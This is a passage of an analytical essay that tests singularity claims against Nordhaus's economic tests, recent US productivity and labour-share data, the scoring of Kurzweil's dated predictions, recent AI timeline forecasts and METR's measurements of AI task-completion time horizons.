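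Kurzweil had in effect assumed linear progress in chess. In 1990 he noted that programs were gaining about 45 points a year while the best human players hardly improved, and he predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. His forecast succeeded because it extended the linear trend in performance instead of the exponential one in hardware. Deep Blue's win also shows the limits of Felten's argument, since steady linear gains were enough for machines to surpass every human player.

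## Productivity, investment and wages

Economic statistics offer another way to test whether progress in computing speeds up everything else. Nordhaus derived his tests from a growth model built around his condition that information must readily replace other goods or inputs.

### When cheap computing speeds up everything

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, or how strongly buyers shift towards whichever of two goods becomes cheaper. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to the price of a haircut. If the elasticity is 2, people buy four times as much computing per haircut, so their spending on computing doubles relative to haircuts. If it is 1, they buy twice as much per haircut and split their money as before. If it is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much per haircut, and computing's share of their spending falls.

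That share matters because the growth of the whole economy is an average of the growth in each sector, weighted by spending. In Nordhaus's example, an economy produces only information and handicrafts. Let productivity rise by 10 percent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, and let information start with 10 percent of spending. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts then grows each year by

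(elasticity − 1) × (10% − 0%)

The table shows how fast total consumption grows, with information's share of spending in brackets.

| Year | Elasticity 0.75 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% (10%) | 1.0% (10%) | 1.0% (10%) |
| 50 | 0.3% (3%) | 1.0% (10%) | 2.8% (28%) |
| 100 | 0.1% (1%) | 1.0% (10%) | 5.8% (58%) |

Computing improves equally fast in all three columns. In the first, people end up spending almost all their money on handicrafts, which never improve, and growth nearly stops. The economist William Baumol described this effect, known as the cost disease, in the 1960s. Even in the last column, growth can't exceed 10 percent, the rate of the faster sector. Consumer demand alone therefore can't produce a singularity, as Nordhaus made clear in a 2017 revision.

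Production has no such ceiling, because computers and software are inputs that the economy also produces. Suppose firms make everything from labour and information capital. Then

growth of output = *α* × (*h* + *k*) + (1 − *α*) × *n*

where *α* is capital's share of income, *h* is the yearly improvement in the quality of capital, *k* is the growth in its quantity and *n* is the growth of the workforce. With an elasticity below one, *α* shrinks towards zero and output per person stops growing. With an elasticity of exactly one, *α* is constant and growth is steady. Above one, *α* rises towards 100 percent. Each unit of capital then produces more every year, and part of the extra output pays for more capital, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. This is Kurzweil's double exponential again, but here the technology improves at a constant rate and all the acceleration comes from replacing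 labour with capital.

Nordhaus simulated such an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but their wages are growing by 200 percent a year by year 80 because output grows faster than their share falls.

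Machines have replaced people completely in some tasks. In the nineteenth century, employers prized "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. Mechanical calculators ended the demand for them. The model does not determine how many other jobs machines will eliminate, so Nordhaus looked for evidence in American data.

### Seven tests

The table lists the tests in his 2015 paper. Multifactor productivity is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Information capital here means information-processing equipment plus intellectual property such as software and research.

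| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | US figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Multifactor productivity grows ever faster | 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, slowing slightly | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Up about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and almost 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital prices | Fall ever faster relative to wages | Fell 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
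| Capital-output ratio | Rises rapidly | Fell 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same periods | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages | Grow ever faster | Rose 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |
| Consumer demand | Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Shifted slightly away from them | Negative |

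Productivity is the most direct test, because the theory predicts faster growth. Nordhaus noted that a speedup in productivity would prove little, since it could have many causes. The lack of one is more informative. In his later figures by decade, productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014, when the Internet reached most Americans.

The rise in capital's share of income supports the theory, but Nordhaus did not know what had caused it. He counted all income not paid to employees as capital income, including the rental value of people's own homes and some of what the self-employed earn from their work. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share reaches 80 percent. If the share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, the fastest trend he measured, it would reach 80 percent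 in the United States in 2100, give or take twenty years.

The tests of capital prices and the capital-output ratio fail because most capital consists of buildings and ordinary machinery. The stock of software grew 18 percent a year faster than output between 1960 and 1990, but it was too small to affect total capital much. In 2000–2012, it grew only 3 percent a year faster than output.

Information capital's share has more than doubled since 1960, but all the increase since 1990 came from intellectual property. The share of computers and other information equipment fell from 4.5 to 3.7 percent, partly because they became much cheaper. Nordhaus calculated that information capital's share would take more than a century to reach 80 percent.

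The result of the demand test is less negative than it appears in the table. Across up to 90 categories of consumer spending since 1929, spending tended to shift towards categories with rising relative prices, as in Baumol's cost disease. But in a sample of well-measured categories, this shift reduced growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, or 0.015 points without petrol. Between 1990 and 2013, spending moved slightly towards categories with falling relative prices, but the change was not statistically significant.

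Nordhaus also looked at warfare, where commanders have strong reasons to replace people with machines. The share of American defence spending that went to pay rose slightly over two decades in which the military used drones and robots.

### What changed in the published version

Nordhaus revised the paper in 2017 and published it in 2021. The final version has six tests, all on the production side, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). He dropped capital prices and wages from the list and added two tests. One directly checks whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, and the other checks whether official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity.

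In the 2017 revision, four of the six results were negative or ambiguous, and the two positive ones were the same as before. The ambiguous result was the elasticity, which was so close to one that Nordhaus could not tell whether it was above or below. This uncertainty is serious because, in his model, a value slightly below one leads to stagnation and a value slightly above one leads to explosive growth. The estimates for information capital alone were mostly above one, although the elasticity for its equipment component may have fallen below one since 2000.

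Losing the wage test matters little, because it treats all workers alike. Nordhaus himself showed that if machines can fully replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones, unskilled wages fall with the price of machines while skilled wages rise sharply, and an average could hide both changes.

### Does a failed model mean a failed theory?

In *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson counted four of the six production-side predictions in the 2015 paper as having the wrong sign, and added that the best estimates put the elasticity below one. But he pointed out that other models of a singularity are possible, and challenged readers to find a simple, concrete one that fits the data better.

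Hanson was right to limit his conclusion to this model. It assumes that the quality of capital improves at a constant rate, whatever happens in the rest of the economy, so it leaves out Good's loop, in which machines design better machines. The tests therefore provide evidence about claim 3, the spread of acceleration to the economy, but almost none about claim 4.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) sets out a model with more feedback. Firms collect data as they produce, the data help them automate more work, and the extra output pays for more capital. Data have diminishing returns and capital wears out, so neither alone can produce more than finite growth. Together, they drive output in the model to infinity at a finite date. The model doesn't start from Nordhaus's assumption that capital easily replaces labour, so his condition is not the only route to explosive growth, but this kind of model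 also needs to pass empirical tests.

A commenter in the online discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus used only a little short-term data and a model with strong built-in assumptions about technology, but still took the tests as evidence against an early singularity. The commenter reasoned that fast acceleration tends to follow fast acceleration, so forty years of relative stagnation suggest a delay of at least twenty to forty more years.

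The forecasts of a century are the weakest part of the paper. Nordhaus called the method "primitive", and it isn't consistent with his own model. If capital's share starts at 40 percent and initially rises by 0.47 points a year, a straight-line projection reaches 80 percent after 85 years. In a version of his model with an elasticity of 1.25, initial capital growth of 3 percent a year and annual depreciation of 5 percent, it takes about 65 years, because faster growth allows more investment in capital.

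Automation can make productivity growth accelerate much more sharply. Nordhaus used the example of aircraft pilots to explain why a singularity would differ from earlier inventions: productivity doubles when the number of pilots falls from two to one, but becomes infinite when it falls from one to zero. If a job consists of 100 equally long tasks and machines take over one a year at no cost, output per worker rises by 1 percent in the first year, 2 percent in the 51st, 11 percent in the 91st and 100 percent in the 99th. Someone who measured only the first fifty years would see nothing unusual and would forecast growth of about 2 percent a year.

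This is a good reason not to rely on the date of 2100. But even here growth passes 5 percent about twenty years before the end, so Nordhaus had some reason to expect plenty of warning. The warning would be shorter if machines took over tasks at an increasing pace, and there might be none in the economic data if the decisive change happened inside a few laboratories.

### Do the statistics miss free digital goods?

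Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that productivity was already surging but that nobody had a good way to measure it. A phone now replaces a camera, a map and a torch. National accounts value goods at their market price, so a free map adds nothing to measured output, and a better phone at the same price adds too little if statisticians underestimate the improvement.

Nordhaus replied that businesses buy most information technology, about 77 percent of it in 2002. If a free online service helps an airline fly the same routes with fewer staff, the gain appears in the airline's productivity even if the statistics don't count the service itself. That leaves consumers' purchases, about 2.5 percent of GDP. If statisticians understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, which he considered an upper limit, measured growth in the whole economy would be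 0.25 points too low. His paper gives the figure as 0.025, ten times too small, and concludes that the understatement hardly matters.

He also estimated the value of free services from the time people spend on them. He assumed that 245 million adults each spent an hour and a half a day online, a third of it for personal purposes, and that each of those hours was worth $9 more than whatever it replaced. The paper gives a total of about $135 billion a year, but these assumptions yield

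245 million × 0.5 hours × 365 × $9 = about $400 billion

or roughly 2 percent of GDP in 2015. Spread over the twenty years since 1995, this would add about 0.1 points a year to growth, not the 0.04 he reported.

Both corrections favour Varian, but they are small compared with the productivity gap he had to explain. The economist Chad Syverson measured that gap in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). American output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. Without the slowdown, the economy would have produced about $3 trillion more in 2015, more than seven times the corrected value of free services.

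Syverson found other problems with Varian's explanation. Productivity also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used more digital technology. If hidden digital output accounted for even a modest part of the missing $3 trillion, the digital industries must have grown several times as much as the official figures show. National income did exceed measured output after 2004, as it might if companies were paying people to make free products, but the gap had opened before the slowdown and came from high profits rather than high pay.

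This convincingly answers the claim that the slowdown was an illusion, though it doesn't show that free services are worth little. Earlier statistics also missed much of the value of the inventions that Gordon lists, such as running water, so the error would have to be growing to hide an acceleration. Nordhaus found no sign of a growing error in industries outside information technology, where computers that improved more than the statistics showed should have raised productivity.

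### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Nordhaus wanted others to repeat his tests, and productivity has improved since he wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly figures vary widely, but the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the bureau's finding that productivity rose 2.1 percent over the past year and has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019.

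An improvement of 0.7 percentage points is valuable, since output per hour now doubles in about 32 years instead of 47. But growth is still slower than it was between 1995 and 2004, and far below the 14 percent a year that Kling's test required for the decade ending in 2025.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, is more optimistic about the recent figures. He argues that companies first spend years reorganising their work around a new technology, which costs money and produces little, and that the benefits come later. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent and saw the start of a "harvest phase". He inferred this from the economy's continued growth in a year when employers added only 181,000 jobs.

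Later data have not supported that timing. According to revised official figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), productivity grew 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. Together with the 2.1 percent for the latest year, these figures show that productivity growth slowed while the use of AI spread. Two years of data can't rule out later gains, though.

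CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* likens the recent rise in productivity to that of 2009 rather than that of the 1990s. From 1995 to 2000, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year, above the norm of 3 percent. In 2009, productivity rose because companies cut working hours faster than output fell. Over the past year, output grew by only 2.3 percent, which supports the comparison with 2009, but hours rose by 0.2 percent instead of collapsing.

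Workers may also have used generative AI too little for it to affect the totals much. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that they were using it in 5.7 percent of working hours by mid-2025. If it made each of those hours 25 percent more productive, total output per hour would be about 1.4 percent higher, and that gain would be spread over the years since the tools appeared.

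Capital's share of income continues to rise. Labour's share fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, leaving 47 percent for capital. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 2096, almost the same date as before. But his method gives very different results for different periods. GDN Online reported that labour's share fell from 53.7 to 52.9 percent in the second quarter, before the latest revisions. If it fell by that much every quarter, capital's share would reach 80 percent in about ten years.

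Slow wage growth is a reason to doubt that Nordhaus's model explains the fall in labour's share of income. In his simulation, wages grow faster and faster as that share shrinks, but hourly pay after inflation rose by 1.0 percent over the past year, less than half as fast as productivity. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of well-paid manufacturing jobs abroad among the causes of the long decline. These could reduce labour's share while wages grow slowly, even if machines don't replace labour.

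The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks twelve indicators, including three of Nordhaus's. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence overall. It rated growth in output, labour productivity and multifactor productivity as neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital.

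The lab rates evidence as "strong" by comparing recent data with what would have been likely if each indicator had stopped trending in 2010. An indicator can therefore score as strong evidence just by continuing an old upward trend, which is how the lab describes both of these. They show that the economy is still moving in the direction Nordhaus described, but not that it is moving faster.

The lab left out his capital-output ratio because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. Companies may build up machines before they know how to use them, which would raise it, but in an automated economy each machine would eventually produce more and more, which would lower it. The negative result on that test in 2015 was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed.

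### An investment boom is not yet a productivity boom

Spending on AI has grown much faster than productivity. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasts suggested they would spend about twice as much in 2026. The 2025 figure equals more than 1 percent of American GDP, though the companies spent some of it abroad.

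When a company builds a data centre, national accounts count the construction as output that year, whether or not anyone uses the building profitably. An investment boom can therefore raise GDP well before AI makes any other company more efficient. Imported chips do not add to GDP in this way, because the accounts subtract imports.

More equipment also raises output per hour even if technology stands still. Economists separate the two effects with

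labour productivity growth = multifactor productivity growth + *α* × growth in capital per hour

If capital's share, *α*, is 40 percent and capital per hour grows by an extra 2 percent a year, labour productivity grows 0.8 percentage points faster even without technical progress. That would be enough to explain the whole improvement since 2019. Multifactor productivity is the better test of technical progress, and the Stanford lab found no break in it.

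Wachter and Wachter infer from the size of the companies' investment how large a productivity boom their managers expect, since the companies risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow to match. The inference is reasonable, and these managers know more about AI than most forecasters. But their expectations could be wrong, as were those of the telephone companies that also risked bankruptcy on a forecast of demand and laid too much fibre around 2000.

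Interest rates give some indication of what other investors expect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand a higher return. The Stanford lab counts the ten-year interest rate after inflation as mild evidence, because it is high but still within its historical range. Heavy government borrowing could also raise the rate.

### Faster coding and the rest of the job

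Programming is a good place to look for early gains because, according to The Economist, people use Anthropic's AI model Claude mainly to help them write code. But more code does not necessarily mean more useful programs. Developers can make more changes just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and customers may not need a change even if it works.

Bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described also limit the gain. Before a release, someone has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. If coding takes 40 percent of the time, and AI makes it three times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases rises by only 36 percent. Even instant coding would raise it by only 67 percent.

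In this example, programming resembles Nordhaus's economy with an elasticity below one, in which the slow tasks limit how fast output grows. That would change if AI also took over reviewing and testing, which are easier to automate than nursing or carpentry because they too are done entirely on a computer.

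## How dated predictions have turned out

Advocates of the singularity have put dates on their predictions since the 1960s, and many of those dates have passed. Kurzweil has the longest list. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in hundreds of short statements, many of them about computers.

### Scoring the same book

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct" (likely to come true within a couple of years), 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had earlier counted 108 predictions in the book and rated 102 of them entirely or essentially correct. Dan Luu notes that others often repeat the 86 percent figure, including Peter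 Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited outside volunteers from two online forums to judge them. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order and graded them from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 meaning "cannot decide". One person graded all 172 and another only 10, and together the nine gave about three grades per statement.

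Armstrong's instructions helped Kurzweil by giving predictions until 2011 to come true and telling judges not to mark down trivial ones. They also hurt him, because judges were to give vague statements no benefit of the doubt and count a prediction only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. A second group, on the volunteering website Youtopia, followed nearly the same rules but chose which statements to grade.

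In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, using 105 statements and 34 judges. The table takes those results from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| | Kurzweil, for 2009 | Nine volunteers, for 2009 | Youtopia, for 2009 | 34 volunteers, for 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 147 | 172 | 171 | 105 |
| Grades given | 147 | 531 | 204 | 3,078 |
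| Correct, fully or nearly | 86% | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Partially correct or undecided | 12% | 11% | 13% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 2% | 46% | 57% | 67% |

The nine volunteers' result is the best estimate for 2009, because the Youtopia group gave most statements only one grade and its members could see one another's answers. It is still rough, since the volunteers may not know how widely people use an obscure product. One reader suggested showing them Kurzweil's arguments to see how many grades would change.

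The judges also disagreed with each other. For 2019, the standard deviation of the grades for each statement averaged 0.97. Perfect agreement would give 0, grades spread evenly over the scale would give 1.4, and an even split between "true" and "false" would give 2. The judges disagreed most about the statement that students rarely lacked access to a computer, which had a standard deviation of 1.7.

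### What counts as common?

The gap between Kurzweil's score and Armstrong's has more to do with what words such as "common" and "typical" mean than with timing. Kurzweil complained that critics treated predictions as false when they were only a few years early, but this explains little of the gap because Armstrong also allowed two extra years.

Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing music players clipped to sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. But a gadget in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket, and few people wore computers as jewellery in 2009.

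He also predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech. By his own account, nobody could buy one in June 2009. Translation apps came out later that year, and one topped the Japanese iPhone chart within days. That shows people were interested in the apps, but not that they commonly used them. He made a similar case for three-dimensional chips, but he cited a forecast that one important type would have only 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015.

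He considered the prediction that people would typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies "essentially correct". He counted the printer on the desk to get close to a dozen, and he expected multi-core processors to raise the number. One of Armstrong's readers objected that a multi-core processor is still one computer.

Kurzweil was sometimes right to complain, however. He had predicted only that displays that project images onto the eye would exist. A critic marked this prediction as false, although the US Army was already using such displays.

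Scores also depend on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One judge marked the first statement false and the second true, which Armstrong's method counts as one miss and one hit, though expecting ordinary local roads took no foresight. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score, because one wrong assumption may produce several wrong statements.

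### Which kinds of prediction came true

Kurzweil did well at predicting products that mainly needed smaller and cheaper parts. He predicted that people would mostly use portable computers, which would become much thinner, and that most would have no moving parts. Laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time in late 2008, and by then flash memory had replaced disks in most music players.

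His worst predictions for 2019 concerned virtual reality. He expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so realistic that people could mistake a caller for someone in the room, and convincing artificial touch to be widely available. Every judge who graded these statements marked them false. Nobody had worked out how to simulate touch convincingly, and most people were content with a flat screen.

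Changes in social habits are even harder to date. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019. The technology was ready, but people preferred to meet in person until the pandemic stopped them a few months later. Judges gave their highest accuracy ratings to the predictions that there would still be an underclass and that privacy would still be a political issue despite strong encryption. The second took some foresight in 1999, but neither depends on accelerating technology.

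Medicine has advanced more slowly than he predicted. In 2009 he predicted longer lives for most Americans by 2020, but life expectancy rose by less than four months between 2010 and 2019 and then fell in the pandemic. ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reports that he now expects "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, in the early 2030s.

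Kurzweil's predictions about software have aged better. In 2020, a reader of Armstrong's results noted that speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had all become good enough just in time for 2019. The methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect this. Kurzweil also predicted that large neural networks would be widely used, but he expected them to run on carbon nanotube chips, and chips are still made of silicon.

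### Would a steady exponential have done as well?

Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. The leader on the November 2009 Top500 list, which ranks the world's fastest computers, reached 1.76 quadrillion, so his prediction was too high by a factor of 11. He replied that IBM would have a 20-quadrillion machine running in 2012, and it did.

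Someone writing in late 1998 could instead have extended the trend since 1993. The top speed had doubled every 14.5 to 17.5 months, depending on which of the two 1993 lists is the starting point. Those rates give an estimate of 0.25 to 0.74 quadrillion calculations per second for 2009, which is too low by a factor of 2.4 to 7. Growth sped up to a doubling about every 13 months, but Kurzweil's prediction required a doubling in less than ten months.

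Most of his predictions can't be used to tell accelerating growth from steady exponential growth. If price-performance had followed his formula from 1999, it would have been only 1.4 times higher after ten years than under a steady exponential starting at the same rate, and 4.5 times higher after twenty. A difference of 1.4 times is too small to detect by checking whether laptops became thin by 2009. After thirty years the ratio would be 35, but price-performance is already far below what the formula predicts, including its forecast of brain-scale computing for $1,000 by 2023.

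Much of the evidence in Kurzweil's 2010 essay describes steady growth. He cited Cooper's law, under which wireless capacity doubles every 30 months, a much longer doubling time than the one he had given in 2001. He also wrote that Internet traffic was doubling every year, although its growth had already fallen below that rate.

However, even extrapolating a steady exponential works better than guessing. One of Armstrong's readers proposed as a control group the predictions in a 1998 book by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future by "remote viewing". McMoneagle expected the average computer of 2008 to have 128 megabytes of working memory. A typical new PC had about 64 megabytes in 1998, and doubling that every two years gives 2 gigabytes for 2008, which is about what buyers got. One bad guess is hardly a fair control, but nobody has established how many of Kurzweil's predictions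 an informed person would have got right in 1999. Armstrong thought that getting even 30 percent right was much better than chance, given how specific many of the predictions were.

### The dates that are still open

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because enthusiasts had been making similar claims about AI for thirty years, and a prediction of "within thirty years" has no fixed deadline if people keep repeating it. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same range. Such intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and the 2030 limit is still four years away.

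In 1999 Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, and in 2005 he predicted the singularity for 2045. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports that his 2024 book keeps both dates. He also has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by conversation.

In his 2010 essay, Kurzweil argued that if a computer didn't pass the Turing test until 2033, he would lose his bet with Kapor but his vision would still be essentially correct, because Kapor was implying that he was wrong by centuries. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks machines will never pass, but it doesn't defend the law of accelerating returns, which is a claim about *when* things happen.

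The table compares these dates with newer ones. The milestones differ, so the dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably before 2001 |
| Vinge | 1993 and 2010 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 and 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 or 2029 |
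| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The last two rows come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) and assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. They count an AI as outperforming the best researchers if a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

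Their main new evidence was a report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, on the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. From it they estimated that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November in even their most aggressive forecast. They discarded the runs of their model that didn't match the new estimate, and in the remaining runs the superhuman researcher arrived in about February 2027. Adding an estimate for May 2026 moved the date later again. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

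A model that predicted the present so poorly should not inspire much confidence about next year, in either direction. The methods also rely on much of the same evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report before publication, so outsiders can't check it.

Other forecasts have moved quickly too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's date for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Hassabis said in December 2025 that human-level AI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in two or three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

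The record of recent forecasts is mixed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own group's best-known scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. Both findings can be true because their scenario predicted much faster progress than most forecasts did.

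Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts rely too much on tidy test problems. In internal data from OpenAI and Google, AI completed much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts implied, and at OpenAI the gap grew between June and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

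Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029, which many experts once considered far too early, is now later than some serious forecasts. This makes his date more plausible than it was but doesn't confirm it. Today's forecasters read the same reports and often know one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their forecasts independently.

### A right date for the wrong reason

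If human-level AI arrives by 2029, that won't show that Kurzweil's curve was right. He expected cheap hardware to match the brain's computing power and brain scans to reveal how to program that hardware. The leading AI systems instead learned mainly from huge collections of text and other data, on hardware that costs far more than $1,000. A company that buys 100,000 chips at $30,000 each spends $3 billion, which is three million times the $1,000 Kurzweil assumed. That far more than makes up for each dollar buying a few hundred times less computing than he predicted.

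The amount of computing needed was also a guess. Vinge described a 1992 workshop on thinking machines where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected a gap of up to ten billion. These estimates differ by a factor of ten million, or 31 years of progress if computing power doubles every 16 months. A forecaster could therefore get the date right by luck in choosing a figure for the brain's power.

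The date of 2045 depends even more directly on prices. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it as an extrapolation of hardware combined with a guess about how much computing would transform society. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. At a trillion dollars a year, people would then add

10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 calculations per second

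every year, a billion times his estimate for all human brains together. But the average AI chip sold in late 2025 delivered 1.8 × 10^14 for $1,000. If that doubles every 1.7 years, it will reach 10^26 in about 2092. Spending ten times as much would bring the same yearly total forward by less than six years.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. This doesn't refute his argument that such a machine could design a better one, because the argument didn't depend on the date.

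## AI as a direct test of self-reinforcing progress

AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones, so researchers can ask whether a better system brings the next one sooner. This is a more direct test of claim 4, that machine intelligence will improve itself, than any price curve, because price data can't separate the effect of better computers from that of extra spending.

Suppose a company would progress at a pace *g* without AI, and AI multiplies that pace by *m*. Self-reinforcing progress requires *m* to rise as AI improves, but test scores measure only the combined pace, *m* × *g*. Estimating *m* therefore requires an estimate of *g*, which nobody can observe.

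### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, the research group mentioned earlier, measures AI systems by their "time horizon". As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. A simple version of the curve is

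chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time people take, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the AI completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. AI is usually several times faster than people when it succeeds. The people METR timed were new to each task, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

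*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with more and longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

| Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
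|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original set of 170 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original set of 170 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Larger set of 228 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original set of 170 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Larger set of 228 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | New, harder tasks | about 110 days | 10 times |

Progress since 2024 has clearly been faster than the long-run average. But the latest estimate of the doubling time is no shorter than the earlier ones for models since 2024, so the table shows no sign that the doubling time is still shrinking. This looks more like the two-piece exponential that fitted much of the older data on information technology than like Kurzweil's double exponential. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks, and changing the tasks reduced the estimate for models since 2024 from 109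 days to 89.

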